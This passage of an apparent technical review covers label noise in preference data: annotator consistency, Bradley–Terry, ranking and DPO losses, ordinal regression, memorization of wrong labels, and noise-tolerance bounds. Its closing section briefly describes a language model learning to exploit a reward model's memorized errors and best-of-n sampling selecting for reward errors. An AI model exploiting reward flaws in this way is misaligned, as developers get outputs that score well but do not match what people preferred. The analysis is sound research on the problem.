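They also simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority vote whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. According to the abstract, filtering changes the verdict for 18.6% of prompts, which may be the sum of these two counts. If so, removing the less consistent annotators changed the verdict for about 11% of prompts.

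The ratio is also a questionable measure of reliability, because it doesn't use repeated items. A theme can include both mild and severe prompts. An annotator who distinguishes between them will have a higher ratio than one who rates every prompt the same, so the filter may remove some careful annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering would improve a reward model.

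One recommendation for new datasets is to show annotators 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. For example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The recommended number of repeats is 15 to 20 per annotator, but even with 20, the standard error of an annotator's self-consistency is about 10 percentage points, so the check will only identify very unreliable annotators. It also can't detect an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something the developer didn't intend.

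### When people contradict a reward function

Simulated robot tasks usually come with a reward function, a formula that a programmer writes to score behaviour, so researchers can compare human preferences with it. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* for two datasets in which people compared clips of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The human labels contradicted the reward function 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other, and Yang and colleagues call them exceptionally noisy.

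Random error is a poor explanation for these figures. Random choices would contradict the reward function about half the time, and slips alone wouldn't push the rate much above that. People may have been judging by a different standard, such as how smoothly the hand moved, or there may be a technical cause, such as the way the comparison handled ties. In either case, 60% is how often the labels disagree with one programmer's formula, and it is an error rate only if that formula is the right answer.

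Yang and colleagues trained policies (controllers) on these labels, and the policies still scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the pen tasks. The labels may have contributed little to these scores, because the training for these tasks also included a term for imitating recorded actions. Training on a fixed set of recordings can also produce good behaviour when the rewards are wrong, a problem known as the survival instinct. Yang and colleagues ran most of their other experiments on a different benchmark to avoid this problem.

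Collecting several judgements of each pair would help to settle the matter, because people who agree with each other while contradicting the formula are probably using a different standard. An older study, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), came close to this test. It had 50 people judge each pair of clips of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run, and compared the majority vote with simulated labels, which always favoured the clip with the higher reward.

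In the first round, the human and simulated labels matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. People agreed little with each other (Fleiss' kappa was about 0.1). Even so, policies trained on the human labels did better at this stage, scoring 0.66 for standing and 0.87 for walking, compared with 0.54 and 0.69 for policies trained on the simulated labels. A score of 1 equals the performance of a policy trained directly on the reward function. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the human labels helped because they included ties, which the simulated labels never did.

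By the last round, kappa had risen to 0.45, but the policies trained on human labels had fallen behind. For standing, they averaged 0.61 over the rest of training, compared with 0.96 for the policies trained on simulated labels. Metcalf and colleagues think that people found it harder to judge behaviour that was already close to the goal. The rise in agreement doesn't fit this explanation well. People may instead have agreed on a standard that differed from the reward function. In one example, the figure they had trained to walk was running.

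High agreement was also a poor way to choose training labels. After the first round, training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement gave a score of 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.87 for 100 random pairs. The high-agreement pairs did worse than random pairs for standing too, and about the same for running. The pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results on all three tasks.

### How many raters a test item needs

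Most AI evaluations use one to five raters per item, according to Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*. With a fixed budget, adding raters means testing fewer items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, they built a simulator based on five real datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness. They used it to generate ratings for two models, one worse by a known amount, and tested which combinations of items and raters could reliably detect the difference.

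The best combination of items and raters depended on the measure. Many items with a few raters each worked better for measuring how often a model matches the majority vote, while fewer items with more raters each worked better for measuring how well it reproduces the spread of opinion. For example, if raters split 60 to 40 on whether a comment is toxic and a model predicts 90 to 10, the model matches the majority vote but misses most of the disagreement.

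The study's main recommendation, more than ten raters per item, is therefore for evaluations that try to capture the range of opinion. About 1,000 ratings in total were often enough if they were divided well between the number of items and the number of raters per item. An earlier paper, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that for a fixed budget, even 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer.

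Scoring a model against a majority vote can also make it look better than people. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the human majority 72% of the time, while people agreed with each other 56% of the time. The majority vote is less noisy than one person's judgement, so it is easier to match. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring a model against one rater at a time and averaging the results. It also reports how many raters' judgements must be combined to match the model's performance, which is easier to interpret than a percentage when the highest achievable score is unknown.

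### Splitting test data by annotator

Developers usually choose test examples at random from the labeled data, so the same people label both the training set and the test set. A model can then earn a high score by learning those people's habits. Suppose one annotator labels all the cooking questions and likes short answers. The model learns to choose short answers about cooking and scores well because her test labels favor them too, even though other people might disagree with many of its choices.

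To measure how well a model predicts the judgements of new people, developers should reserve some annotators for the test set and use none of their labels in training. The test items should also be new, or the model may have learned the answers from other annotators' labels on the same items.

The precision of a test depends on the number of annotators as well as the number of labels. If a model's accuracy varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 5 points, a test with five annotators has a standard error of at least 2.2 points, however many items each one labels. A calculation that treats all the labels as independent underestimates the error. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that differences between models became less statistically significant when the analysis accounted for variation between annotators.

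Both the split and the analysis require a record of who gave each label, which public benchmarks often omit.

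## Training on pairs: the Bradley–Terry model and ranking losses

A preference pair records which item won, but it gives neither item a score. To train a model that outputs scores, a developer needs an assumption about how scores lead to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a score s and assumes that

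P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two items with equal scores each win half the time, an item that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 wins 95%.

The model also predicts how preferences combine. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If they also prefer B to C 60% of the time, A's score is higher than C's by twice as much, about 0.81, and people should prefer A to C 69% of the time.

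### From choices to a loss

In training, the developer knows the choices and wants the scores. Let z be the score difference, meaning the model's score for the item labelled better minus its score for the other item. The Bradley–Terry model gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(z). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these values, and the best scores are those that make it as large as possible. Maximizing a product is the same as minimizing the sum of the negative logarithms, so each pair contributes

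L(z) = −ln σ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z))

This is the pairwise logistic loss. It is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 when the two scores are equal and approaches zero as the preferred item's score rises further above the other's. When the model scores the preferred item far below the other, the loss is close to −z, so a pair at z = −10 has a loss of about 10.

The gradient with respect to z is

dL/dz = −(1 − σ(z))

The gradient of the Bradley–Terry log loss with respect to each score is equal in size to the probability that the model assigned to the option the annotator rejected. The scores therefore hardly change when the model already gave the annotator's choice a high probability, and they change more as that probability falls.

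Suppose the preferred answer has a score of 1.5 and the other has 1.0. Then z = 0.5, σ(z) = 0.622, the loss is 0.474 and its gradient with respect to z is −0.378. A gradient step of size 1 on both scores raises the first to 1.878 and lowers the second to 0.622. The difference is now about 1.26 and the loss is about 0.25.

### RankNet

Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, applied this loss to neural networks in RankNet, a method they developed at Microsoft for ordering search results. One network scores the first item, the same network with the same parameters scores the second, and the loss depends on the difference. For parameters θ, the gradient is

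∇L(θ) = −(1 − σ(z)) × [∇s(A) − ∇s(B)]

where A is the preferred item. A parameter that raises both scores equally has a gradient of zero, so training doesn't spend effort on it.

RankNet needs pairs only during training. The trained network scores each item separately, so ranking 1,000 web pages takes 1,000 scores. A model that compared two pages at a time would need up to 499,500 comparisons.

Burges and colleagues tested RankNet on 17,004 search queries. People had rated some of the pages for each query from 1 to 5, and the ratings in the training set yielded about 3.5 million pairs. The test used NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives most weight to the top results and equals 1 for a perfect order. A two-layer RankNet scored 0.488 and a single-layer version 0.477. The best competitor, a network that learned a numerical target for each page, scored 0.460. The margins of error were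 about 0.01, so RankNet's lead over the competitor is fairly secure, but the two-layer version may not be better than the single-layer one.

RankNet training was slow at first because it updated the network after every pair. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, describes a faster way. Each pair pushes one page's score up and the other's down by the same amount, so a program can add up the pushes on each page and update the network once per query. This changed the growth in training time from roughly quadratic to roughly linear in the number of pages per query.

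### Hinge and probit losses

Ranking SVM, an older method, uses a different loss on the same kind of pairs. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims took the pairs from people's clicks. If someone skips the second search result and clicks the third, they probably thought the third was more relevant. When the preferred item's score leads by less than 1, Ranking SVM penalizes the shortfall with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z).

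The probit loss comes from a theory the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He suggested that the quality a person perceives in an item varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person prefers whichever item seems better at that moment. In the simplest version of his model, this variation follows a normal distribution with the same spread for every item, and the variations for the two items are independent. If z is measured in standard deviations of the difference between the two perceived qualities, the preferred item wins with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the loss is −ln Φ(z). Replacing the normal distribution of the difference with a logistic one gives the Bradley–Terry model.

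| z | Logistic loss (gradient) | Hinge loss (gradient) | Probit loss (gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 6.00 (−1.00) | 7 (−1) | 20.74 (−6.16) |
| −3 | 3.05 (−0.95) | 4 (−1) | 6.61 (−3.28) |
| 0.5 | 0.47 (−0.38) | 0.5 (−1) | 0.37 (−0.51) |
| 3 | 0.05 (−0.05) | 0 (0) | 0.001 (−0.004) |

The logistic and probit models measure z in different units, so the table is best read down each column. Once a pair is correctly ordered by a margin of more than 1, the hinge loss has no effect on it. The logistic loss keeps pushing the two scores apart, but the push weakens as the gap grows. The probit loss's push weakens much faster.

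The losses differ more on pairs whose scores strongly contradict the label. The logistic and hinge gradients never exceed 1 in size, which for the logistic loss is only twice the gradient at equal scores. The probit gradient keeps growing, and at z = −6 it is almost eight times as large as at equal scores. If the annotator simply pressed the wrong button on such a pair, the probit loss gives that mistake a lot of influence. Burges and colleagues expected a loss that becomes a straight line, as the logistic loss does, to cope better with noisy labels than a squared loss. They didn't test this, but the same argument counts against the probit loss, which grows roughly as z²/2 on these pairs.

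All three losses are convex functions of z, meaning that they curve upwards or run straight and have no separate dips. In Joachims's basic method, the score is a weighted sum of an item's features, which makes the training problem convex too. Gradient descent then can't get trapped in a low point that isn't the lowest, however many labels are wrong. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, because its scores depend nonlinearly on its parameters.

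### Losses for whole lists

RankNet and Ranking SVM both aim to reduce the number of misordered pairs, as Bruch notes in *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (2019). This can be the wrong goal for a list. Burges gives an example in which moving one relevant page down three places from the top and another up five cuts the misordered pairs from 13 to 11, but the user sees a worse first result. His LambdaRank method still trains on pairs but multiplies each pair's gradient by how much swapping the two pages would change NDCG. A fully listwise loss treats the whole ranking as one observation. The Plackett–Luce model, for example, assumes that a person picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on, choosing each item with probability proportional to e^s, where s is the item's score. If three items have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that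 order is 0.665 × 0.731 ≈ 0.49. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and with only two items it equals the pairwise logistic loss.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO applies the same logistic loss directly to a language model. Let π(y) be the probability that the language model gives to a reply y, and let π₀(y) be the probability from a frozen copy of the model, usually the version that has already learned from demonstrations. For a preferred reply A and a rejected reply B, the DPO loss is

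L = −ln σ( β ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

where β is a positive constant. If the score of a reply is defined as s(y) = β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)], the expression inside σ is s(A) − s(B) = z, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), exactly as before. The score measures how much more likely the reply has become since the start of training.

This choice of score comes from the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. If r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible model satisfies

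r(y) = β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + c

where c depends on the prompt but not on the reply. In a comparison of two replies to the same prompt, c cancels, so the log-probability ratios can replace the rewards.

At the start of training, the two models are usually identical, so z = 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.693. Suppose β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one. Then z = 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss would be the same if the preferred reply became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. The DPO loss can therefore fall while the model becomes less likely to write the reply that people preferred.

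### Using the strength of a preference

Annotators often say how much better one answer is, but the plain logistic loss treats "slightly better" and "significantly better" alike. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways developers have adjusted the loss. Meta's Llama 2 project tried adding a margin, m, so that a stronger preference requires a larger gap between the two answers' scores. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues scaled the loss so that a strong preference counts up to three times as much as a weak one. Apple used soft labels, which replace a label that treats the preference as certain with a target probability, p.

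| Method | Loss for one pair | Settings, from strongest to weakest preference | Gradient at z = 0.5, strongest and weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | ln(1 + e^(−(z − m))) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 | −0.92 and −0.38 |
| Scaled | m × ln(1 + e^(−z)) | m = 3, 2, 1 | −1.13 and −0.38 |
| Soft label | −p ln σ(z) − (1 − p) ln σ(−z) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | −0.33 and −0.03 |

The margin and scaled losses keep falling as z grows. The soft-label loss is lowest when σ(z) = p, which is a lead of 2.94 for the strongest preference and 0.62 for the weakest. Beyond that point the loss rises, so training reduces the lead.

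Soft labels can also represent ties. Burges and colleagues gave each tied pair a target of 0.5, so that the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. In a test on artificial data, including ties added 20% more training pairs but barely changed accuracy (69.0% without ties and 68.8% with them, for the largest training set). Those ties came from sorting a computed score into six levels, so the result is weak evidence about ties that people report.

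Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose the margins, weights and target probabilities by hand, with no model of how an annotator decides between "slightly better" and "better". They use ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories, to learn the boundaries from the data. Here z is the first answer's score minus the second's, whichever one won. Thresholds divide the possible values of z into bands, one for each label, with a band around zero for ties. The probability of a label is

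P(label) = σ(upper threshold − z) − σ(lower threshold − z)

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the label that the annotator chose. Suppose that the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative values, and that z = 2. The probability of "better", the band from 1.5 to 3, is σ(1) − σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.35. The probability of "significantly better" is 0.27, and the probability that the annotator prefers the second answer is 0.08.

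Training adjusts the thresholds together with the network. If the model can put every training pair in the right band, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, so they would grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalizing large thresholds.

They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as reward models on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3, and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, which gave 12 comparisons. Their best version, which uses the same thresholds for both answers, came first in seven, and one of the three older adjustments came first in four. The best version averaged 71.1% accuracy over all 12, compared with 69.4% for scaling, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for soft labels. Each result comes from a single training run, so a lead of about two points is modest evidence that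 their version is better.

The method was clearly better at predicting how strong a preference was. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to the older models after training, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%.

They also report that when the ordinal model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the scores differed by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. But the penalty on thresholds also keeps the scores small, so gaps on correctly ranked pairs probably shrank too. The number of errors, which doesn't depend on the size of the scores, fell from 433 to 282.

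### Results with noisy labels

Afsharrad and colleagues then corrupted part of the HelpSteer2 training data. In one experiment they moved labels up or down by one level, and in the other they replaced labels with random ones from the seven available.

| Share of labels corrupted | RewardBench, shifted | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, shifted | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 84.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
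| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 | 66.9 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 | 65.5 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 | 64.7 | 45.2 |

Shifting labels did little harm, but this noise is mild. Moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference. The shifts also went up and down equally often, so they tended to cancel out.

Random labels are a harder test, because three of the seven levels favour the wrong answer. Corrupting 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of the preferences, and corrupting 50% reverses about 21%. At 25%, performance matched the clean result on RM-Bench, but accuracy on RewardBench fell by 3.9 points. Afsharrad and colleagues nevertheless describe performance at 25% as matching the clean result.

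Afsharrad and colleagues trained only ordinal regression models on the corrupted labels, so these experiments don't show that ordinal regression resists noise better than other losses. The results also vary a lot from run to run. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, accuracy was 72.6% with three-quarters of the labels shifted but 88.1% with all of them shifted, and it is hard to see why more noise would help.

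### Limits of the pairwise form

Pairwise losses depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves the loss unchanged. If annotators compare only replies to the same prompt, that number can even differ from prompt to prompt, so scores for different prompts aren't necessarily comparable. A network uses the same parameters to score every prompt, which ties the scores together to some extent, but these labels can't show whether comparisons across prompts are right.

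The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one set of scores describes everyone. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one. The best-fitting difference between their scores is 0.41, the same as if every annotator found the two answers nearly equal and chose the short one 60% of the time. Thurstone first stated his law for one person judging the same pair repeatedly, and considered it safe to extend to a group only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the items.

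Finally, the standard losses treat every recorded choice as what the annotator intended. If everyone prefers A but 16% of the labels are reversed, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.84/0.16) ≈ 1.66. The model still ranks A first, but it counts the slips as real support for B and so underestimates A's lead. Developers can correct for this by building a flip rate into the loss.

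## What wrong labels do to gradient descent

How much harm reversed labels do depends on the amount of data. With unlimited data, uniform flips make preferences look weaker than they are but don't change their order. When data is limited, a large network can also memorize individual mistakes.

### Weaker preferences

Suppose that a share p of people would choose answer A over answer B on reflection, and that every recorded choice has the same flip rate, ε. By the same calculation as for noisy test scores, the recorded share for A is

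(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

With ε = 0.2, a 90% preference looks like 74%, and the ideal score difference under the Bradley–Terry model falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

| True preference for A | Ideal score difference | Recorded preference (ε = 0.2) | Score difference that fits the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

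Strong preferences shrink the most. Even if everyone prefers A, only 80% of the records will favour it, so the fitted difference for a pair can't exceed ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

The order stays the same as long as ε is below 0.5, because the recorded share is then above 50% whenever the true share is. At ε = 0.5 the recorded share is 50% whatever the true share is, and above 0.5 the order is reversed.

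The smaller reward differences still matter in RLHF, because training weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Halving every reward difference has the same effect as doubling the penalty. A developer can lower the penalty to compensate, but flips shrink some differences more than others, so no single setting restores the original balance between reward and penalty.

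The shrunken score differences are also inconsistent with each other. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry model they prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. Flips reduce the recorded rates to 74% for each neighbouring pair and 79% for A over C. But a rate of 74% corresponds to a score difference of 1.05, which would put A about 2.1 ahead of C and imply a rate of 89%. If the dataset has equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit puts neighbouring items 0.82 apart, which predicts 69% for neighbours and 84% for A over C. The order is still right, but the scores fit none of the pairs exactly.

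When label flips are more common on some questions than others, they can reverse which answer the labels favor. Suppose annotators mistake length for quality on one kind of question, and 60% of the labels there are reversed. An answer that should win 90% of comparisons then wins only 42% of them in the data. The model learns to prefer the wrong answer on those questions, however low the average flip rate is across the dataset.

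### How hard each label pulls

The gradient of the pairwise logistic loss has size 1 − σ(z), where z is the score of the answer labeled better minus the score of the other answer. Suppose the model scores the truly better answer 3 points higher. A correct label gives z = 3 and a gradient of size 0.047, while a reversed label gives z = −3 and a gradient of size 0.953, about twenty times as large. For a lead of m points, the ratio is e^m, so it grows as the model becomes more confident in the right answer.

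The number of labels on each side matters too. If 20% are reversed, the correct ones outweigh them at first but not for long:

| Lead of the truly better answer | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a reversed label | Total pull of the correct 80% | Total pull of the reversed 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.215 | 0.146 |
| 1.39 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
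| 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.038 | 0.191 |

With unlimited data, every pair appears many times with both labels, and the pulls balance at a lead of 1.39. Most real datasets have only one label per pair, so a pair with a reversed label has no correctly labeled copies to offset the error. A large network can use something peculiar to that pair, such as an unusual phrase, to reverse the order of its two scores while hardly changing the others. Gradient descent keeps moving in this direction because doing so lowers the training loss.

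### Early learning, then memorization

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled photographs. Later it predicted the wrong labels it had been trained on.

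They then proved that the same two phases occur in a much simpler model, a linear classifier separating two clusters of points. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the gap between the model's prediction and the label. At the start the model is equally unsure about every example, so the contributions are all about the same size. Most labels are correct, so the average contribution points towards the true boundary between the clusters. As the classifier improves, the contributions from correctly labelled examples shrink and those from mislabelled ones grow. Once the wrong labels dominate, the gradient points in directions unrelated to the true boundary. In a space with enough dimensions, the classifier can use those directions to fit every wrong label.

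The proof requires tight clusters and almost as many dimensions as examples. With a flip rate of 20%, for instance, the number of dimensions must be between 80% and 100% of the number of examples. Liu and colleagues show that a wrong label also reverses an example's contribution in a deep network, but they prove the two phases only for the linear model.

### Early stopping

If a network learns the general pattern before the mistakes in the labels, the developer can use early stopping, which means ending training before the network learns those mistakes. The developer regularly tests the model on held-out pairs and keeps the version that did best.

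The held-out labels don't have to be clean. If their errors are random and independent, the measured accuracy rises and falls with the true accuracy, so both peak at the same point. Noise shrinks these changes, though, so the held-out set has to be larger to detect them. Early stopping doesn't protect against a shared bias, because the held-out labels contain it too.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found a modest version of this pattern in reward models. Accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one pass through the training data, at 65% on one dataset and 72% on another, and fell to 63% and 69% after three passes. The training loss dropped sharply each time the model started another pass over the same pairs, which is a sign of memorization. The researchers hadn't added any wrong labels, so some of the decline may come from overfitting to correct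 ones.

Some correct labels are also slow to learn, so early stopping can keep the model from learning them. When training stops, the model may still misrank a pair in which the better answer has a subtle advantage. Liu and colleagues therefore let training continue and add a loss term that keeps the model's predictions close to its earlier ones.

### When wrong labels are learned first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order, with networks fitting wrong answers faster than correct ones in the first stage of training. They trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The training set contained half of all possible sums, some with a random wrong answer. The result held for several variants of gradient descent, and the gap between wrong and correct answers was larger when fewer labels were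 wrong.

In image classification, photographs of dogs look alike, so learning from one correctly labelled dog helps with the others. In this kind of arithmetic, knowing one answer helps little with the next until the network has found the rule, and the networks fitted their training data long before they did well on new sums. Early in training, then, a correct answer is as arbitrary to the network as a wrong one. This difference probably matters because it would remove the correct labels' head start, though it doesn't explain why the wrong ones get ahead.

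Liu and Lu explain the effect by arguing that each step's progress on the wrong labels is shared among fewer examples, so each example gets a larger push. This explanation is incomplete because a smaller group also contributes less to the gradient. They computed each step from the whole training set, but they expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small random batches, which are more common, because different wrong labels then appear at each step.

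Another experiment tested whether the result extends beyond arithmetic by training a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 5% of the labels wrong. After one pass, the network's predictions matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones. After two passes, they matched 6.5% and 46.3%. Chance can account for the higher match with wrong labels after the first pass. A network that misreads 97% of digits will match a randomly chosen wrong label about one time in nine, or 10.8%, without having memorized anything. In the arithmetic task, such coincidences happen less than 1% of the time, so the main result doesn't have this problem.

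Learning from preference data is probably more like learning from photographs than learning to compute remainders, because good answers share many features and training normally uses small batches. The arithmetic result still shows that early stopping works only if the pattern is easier to learn than the exceptions.

A network can memorize wrong labels without losing what else it has learned. Liu and Lu trained a network on sums with 80% of the answers wrong, then recovered nearly perfect accuracy on new sums by keeping only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights. Applying a similar filter to a transformer, the type of network behind language models, cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 100% to 36.8% and raised its accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8%. But the filter relies on knowing in advance that the task's solution is periodic, and nobody has such a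 description of human preferences.

### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven and colleagues measured how much a reward model's prediction for a pair depends on having trained on that pair. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is the average probability the model gives to the annotator's choice when the pair was in the training data, minus the average when it wasn't. If those averages are 95% and 40%, memorization is 0.55. If they are 95% and 93%, the model has learned a rule that covers the pair, and training on the pair itself made little difference.

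They used two datasets, PRISM, with 57,900 pairs, and the English part of Community Alignment, with 137,000. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 models and held out from five. They held out all of a person's pairs together, so that a model couldn't learn that person's tastes from their other choices. They then fitted a small network to predict memorization from features of the answers and the annotators, and estimated how much each feature contributed.

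The model memorized strong preferences more than weak ones. Training on a pair with a large gap in human preference greatly raised the model's confidence in that pair, but the model was not much better at recognizing such pairs when they were held out. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste, because a good model would get the obvious cases from general rules and memorize only the difficult ones. For PRISM, the result is partly due to the training loss, which took account of the size of the preference. The loss for Community Alignment didn't, and there the estimated size of the preference was the strongest predictor of memorization.

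The models also memorized shortcuts that came from how the data were collected:

- PRISM contains answers from 21 language models. The reward models learned to favour the style of the more popular ones and memorized the pairs in which a less popular one won. This was the strongest predictor of memorization in PRISM.
- Community Alignment recruited most of its less educated participants in a separate second wave. The reward models memorized this group's choices but predicted them poorly when they were held out. The group's English and choice of topics didn't differ noticeably from everyone else's.
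- In both datasets, the models learned that longer and more complex answers tend to win, and memorized the pairs in which a simpler one did. Among the most memorized pairs in PRISM were some in which the preferred answer was a single word.
- The models generalized easily to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with the request, but had to memorize those in which people preferred a refusal.

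The findings about length and refusals fit the gradient calculation. Once a model has learned that longer answers usually win, a pair in which the shorter answer won has a large gradient, and the model can reduce the loss by memorizing that pair. This is true whether the annotator chose the shorter answer by mistake or really preferred it.

When annotators share a bias, the correct labels can therefore become the exceptions. In the cast-iron pan example, four of the five annotators chose the long, repetitive answer. If the rest of the dataset looks like this, the model learns the rule "longer is better" and memorizes the few labels that favour the concise answer. It then applies the rule to new questions.

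These results are associations, and the individual estimates are rough because there were only five held-out models per pair. The reward models were also small, with 1 billion parameters, and training adjusted only a small set of parameters added to them. A reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave very similar results.

### How much noise training can tolerate

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derived conditions under which wrong labels do almost no harm. Their theorem covers DPO and two related methods that replace its logistic loss with a squared or a hinge loss. It describes the early phase of training, before memorization, because it assumes a limited number of steps and a loss still fairly close to its starting value.

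The theorem simplifies the data a good deal. Every prompt has the same two possible replies, and one reply is right for half the prompts and the other for the rest. The network represents each prompt as a point on a sphere in d dimensions, and the two kinds of prompt form two clusters. The parameter γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. If the clusters are far enough apart and there are N training pairs, the condition on the flip rate is

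ε ≤ 1/2 − C × [(2 + γ)/γ] × √(ln N / N)

and the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is then, with high probability, at most

c × exp(−dγ² / [5(2 + γ)])

where C and c are constants. The flip rate appears only in the condition. As long as ε stays below the limit, more noise doesn't weaken the guarantee, and the limit approaches one half as the dataset grows.

The bound is very sensitive to how tightly the clusters are packed. With d = 4,096, as in Llama models, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the exponential factor from 0.02 to less than 0.000001.

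To keep the guarantee as noise increases, the number of pairs must grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic terms. That is about 2.8 times as many pairs as with clean data at a flip rate of 20%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. Counting votes gives the same factor, because flips multiply a majority's lead over 50% by 1 − 2ε, and the number of votes needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size.

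Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements that do or don't express a particular attitude, and flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels. One set of statements concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and another concerned a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that can't communicate. The model's internal representations separated the second set much more clearly (a distance of 18.3 between the two averages, compared with 5.1 for the first), and it took more flipped labels to lower accuracy on that set. Across three Llama models, those with better separation were also more robust to flipped labels. But the least robust model was the smallest, so separation may not be the only cause.

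Afsharrad and colleagues found something similar when they corrupted reward-model training data. Accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions stayed between 74% and 90% in every condition except fully random labels. They attribute this stability to clearer preferences about safety.

The theorem assumes that flips are independent and equally likely for every pair. Im and Li suggest using the average flip rate if the rate varies, reasoning that the number of wrong labels is what matters. That seems too optimistic for preference data, because errors concentrated on pairs with a long, bad answer all push the model towards longer answers, whereas errors scattered at random largely cancel in the gradient.

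### From the reward model to the finished model

Errors in a reward model can grow when a developer uses it to train a language model or to select replies. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that reward models memorize mistaken patterns and that the language model then learns to exploit those patterns.

Best-of-n sampling illustrates this. The language model writes n replies, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Each reward reflects the reply's quality plus some error, so increasing n selects for both better replies and larger errors in the reward. This alone would only slow the improvement in quality. For quality to fall, large errors in favour of poor replies must become especially common among the highest rewards.

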